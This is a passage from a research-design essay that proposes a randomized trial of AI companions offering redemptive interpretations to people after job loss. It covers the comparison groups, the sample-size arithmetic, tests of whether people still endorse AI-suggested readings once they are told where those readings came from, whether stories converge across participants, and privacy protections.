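The neutral AI might ask "What happened after that?", and the human listener would type in the same window under the same instructions. Comparing the two AI groups shows the effect of offering a redemptive reading. Comparing the neutral AI with the human listener shows whether it matters that a person is replying, provided participants know whether they are talking to a person or an AI. Comparing the neutral AI with the blank journal is less precise, because the AI both asks questions and replies. To separate the effect of the questions from that of the replies, researchers would need a fifth group that answered the same questions on a form, as in Soh's trial.

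Some participants will mention the AI during the interview, so a research assistant should remove such remarks before coders read the transcript. Interviewers should also guess each person's group at the end. With four equal groups, they would be right about a quarter of the time by chance, and a much better score would mean they hadn't remained blind to group assignment. People in the journal group may also discuss their job loss with ChatGPT at home, which would make the groups look more alike. Researchers can ask about this, but they can't realistically prevent it.

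Researchers should analyze everyone who started, including those who quit after two sessions. If they kept only the people who continued, the groups would no longer differ by chance alone.

### From 392 people to 523

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations, slightly larger than the average benefit of expressive writing, is a reasonable target for continuous outcomes such as a redemption score or well-being. For two groups of equal size, the number in each is

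n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size. If a quarter of participants drop out, each group must start with 392 / 0.75, or about 523 people, which makes 2,092 in all.

Even this may be too few. The video game trial had complete redemption data for only 65.6 per cent of its participants, and at that rate each group would need 598 recruits. Unreliable coding also increases the number needed. With a reliability of 0.67, as in that trial, a true effect of 0.2 would appear as about 0.16 (0.2 × √0.67), and detecting it would take 585 complete accounts per group. Averaging two coders' scores would reduce this to about 490.

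The calculation also covers only one comparison. Testing three, with a strict correction for multiple comparisons, would require about 524 complete accounts per group. Detecting a difference of 0.08, like the one between the coach and the questionnaire in Schimpf's trial, would require about 2,450 per group. A trial of the planned size could therefore miss a small difference between the neutral AI and the journal.

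### Asking again after telling people how it happened

One of the ethical tests for a companion, *Would they still accept it?*, needs a procedure. *AI-Mediated Self* asks whether users are pursuing a future they have considered and chosen, or one the system has made convincing. Simply asking users wouldn't distinguish the two, since someone who finds a future convincing will probably say they chose it.

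In the proposed trial, the interviewer's colleague would take a sentence from Mara's six-month account, such as "It gave me my evenings back." Mara would rate how well it fits her life and say where she thinks the idea came from, then rate it again a week later. Of the people whose accounts contain the reading the AI offered, a random half would see, before their second rating, the passage where the AI suggested it and the instructions the AI had been following. The other half would see these just after their second rating.

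The delay gives people time to think, and the random split separates the effect of disclosure from ordinary second thoughts. Suppose 80 per cent of people who don't yet know where the sentence came from still stand by it, compared with 60 per cent of those who do know. Disclosure has then reduced support for the interpretation by 20 percentage points. Mara's guess about where the idea came from is also useful, because she might endorse the idea while wrongly believing she thought of it herself.

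This is the trial's least precise measurement. If 34 per cent of the 392 people include the theme, about 133 would remain, with about 67 in each half, and the 95 per cent interval around the 20-point difference would run from about 5 to 35 points. People may also reject a good idea out of embarrassment that it came from a machine, or defend a bad one because they have already told their friends. Asking them to retell the event afterwards, as well as rate a sentence, would show whether they had changed the story.

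### Do the stories grow alike?

Li and colleagues compared trait ratings for every pair of people, which made their result look more certain than it was. They also cite an experiment in which people's writing became more alike when they used an AI writing assistant. Neither result shows whether people tell more similar stories months later, without the AI.

Coders could describe each retelling by features such as where it begins, who caused the trouble, how it ends and how much agency the teller has. The distance between two stories would be the proportion of features on which they differ. Researchers would calculate the average distance between stories within each AI group and the gap between the two averages. They would then randomly reshuffle people between the groups thousands of times, recalculating the gap each time. If very few shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one, chance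 would be an unlikely explanation. Shuffling people rather than pairs of stories avoids treating the many pairs that include the same person as independent evidence.

Uptake alone would produce some convergence. If the proportion of redemption stories rose from 60 to 80 per cent, the chance that two randomly chosen stories differed on redemption would fall from 48 to 32 per cent. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with the endings removed, to see whether people had also come to start their stories in the same place or blame the same causes. They should also compare the groups' first interviews, in case one group's stories were already more alike.

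The human listeners are a useful comparison because 20 of them would probably favour different plots. But a finding about one AI model wouldn't apply to every model, and the test needs many people. If story scores were normally distributed, a test with 392 people per group could reliably detect a difference in the spread of scores only if it were about 14 per cent or more.

### Better or merely different

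If researchers counted more redemption as an improvement, the group whose AI offered redemption would do better almost by definition. They need to choose in advance outcomes that don't depend on the plot, such as depressive symptoms, sleep or whether people are back in touch with friends they had avoided. If uptake were 12 points but these outcomes were no better than with the neutral AI, the companion would have changed people's stories without a detectable benefit.

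Better outcomes would show that offering the reading helped on average, but not that the new story was the reason, since the companion may also have seemed more encouraging. An average can also hide harm, so researchers should report how many people in each group became clearly worse.

Benefit also depends on what the person wanted, which is why the first interview covers their hopes. Someone who wanted to understand what went wrong hasn't achieved that if they end up cheerful but understand it no better. The checkable facts help show whether an improvement in well-being comes from a false belief. Mara, for example, might feel better in June because she now believes, wrongly, that the publisher begged her to stay.

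Mara's account could also improve without becoming happier. Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann (2024), in *Shadows of wisdom*, tested how well language models could recognise perspective-taking and the search for compromise in 347 adults' accounts of a workplace conflict. Coders could use the same categories to check whether Mara's story now includes her former deputy's point of view.

### Privacy and the effects of being asked

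The trial would have to store some of the most private material people produce and link it to interviews and health questionnaires. Nepal and colleagues scanned their transcripts for names and other direct identifiers, paraphrased conversations instead of quoting them, and kept the originals within the research team. However, they sent the de-identified text to outside companies' models for coding. The terms barred the companies from training on the text but allowed them to keep it, typically for up to 30 days.

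Removing names protects a life story less than it protects most data. A former colleague could recognise Mara from the nine-year wait, the three months as head of the desk and the evening class. Her account also includes her deputy, who never agreed to take part. Running the coding model on the university's own computers would at least keep the text in one place. Deleting the transcripts after coding would protect people further, but then nobody could check the codes or apply a better method later. Participants should know about these choices before they write anything. Galatzer-Levy's team, for example, told veterans just before the interview that researchers might analyse the transcripts with machine learning.

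The interviews themselves may also change the stories. *AI-Mediated Self* describes voice-based systems for reporting pain that recorded people's symptoms and also made them more aware of how those symptoms fluctuated. A life story interview requires far more of people than a pain report does. Mara might connect the closure to her dinners with her son for the first time while answering the interviewer, and the saying-is-believing experiments suggest that she may then come to believe what she said.

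The interviews don't by themselves make the comparison between groups unfair, because everyone has the same ones, but they could hide an effect. If the first interview helped everyone settle on a version of events, the companion would have less to influence, and the trial would underestimate its effect on people who aren't interviewed. Researchers could test for this by leaving out the one-month interview for a random half of each group and comparing the two halves at six months. The one-month results would then be less precise, because with half as many people the margin of error around an uptake of 12 points would grow from about 6 points to about 9.
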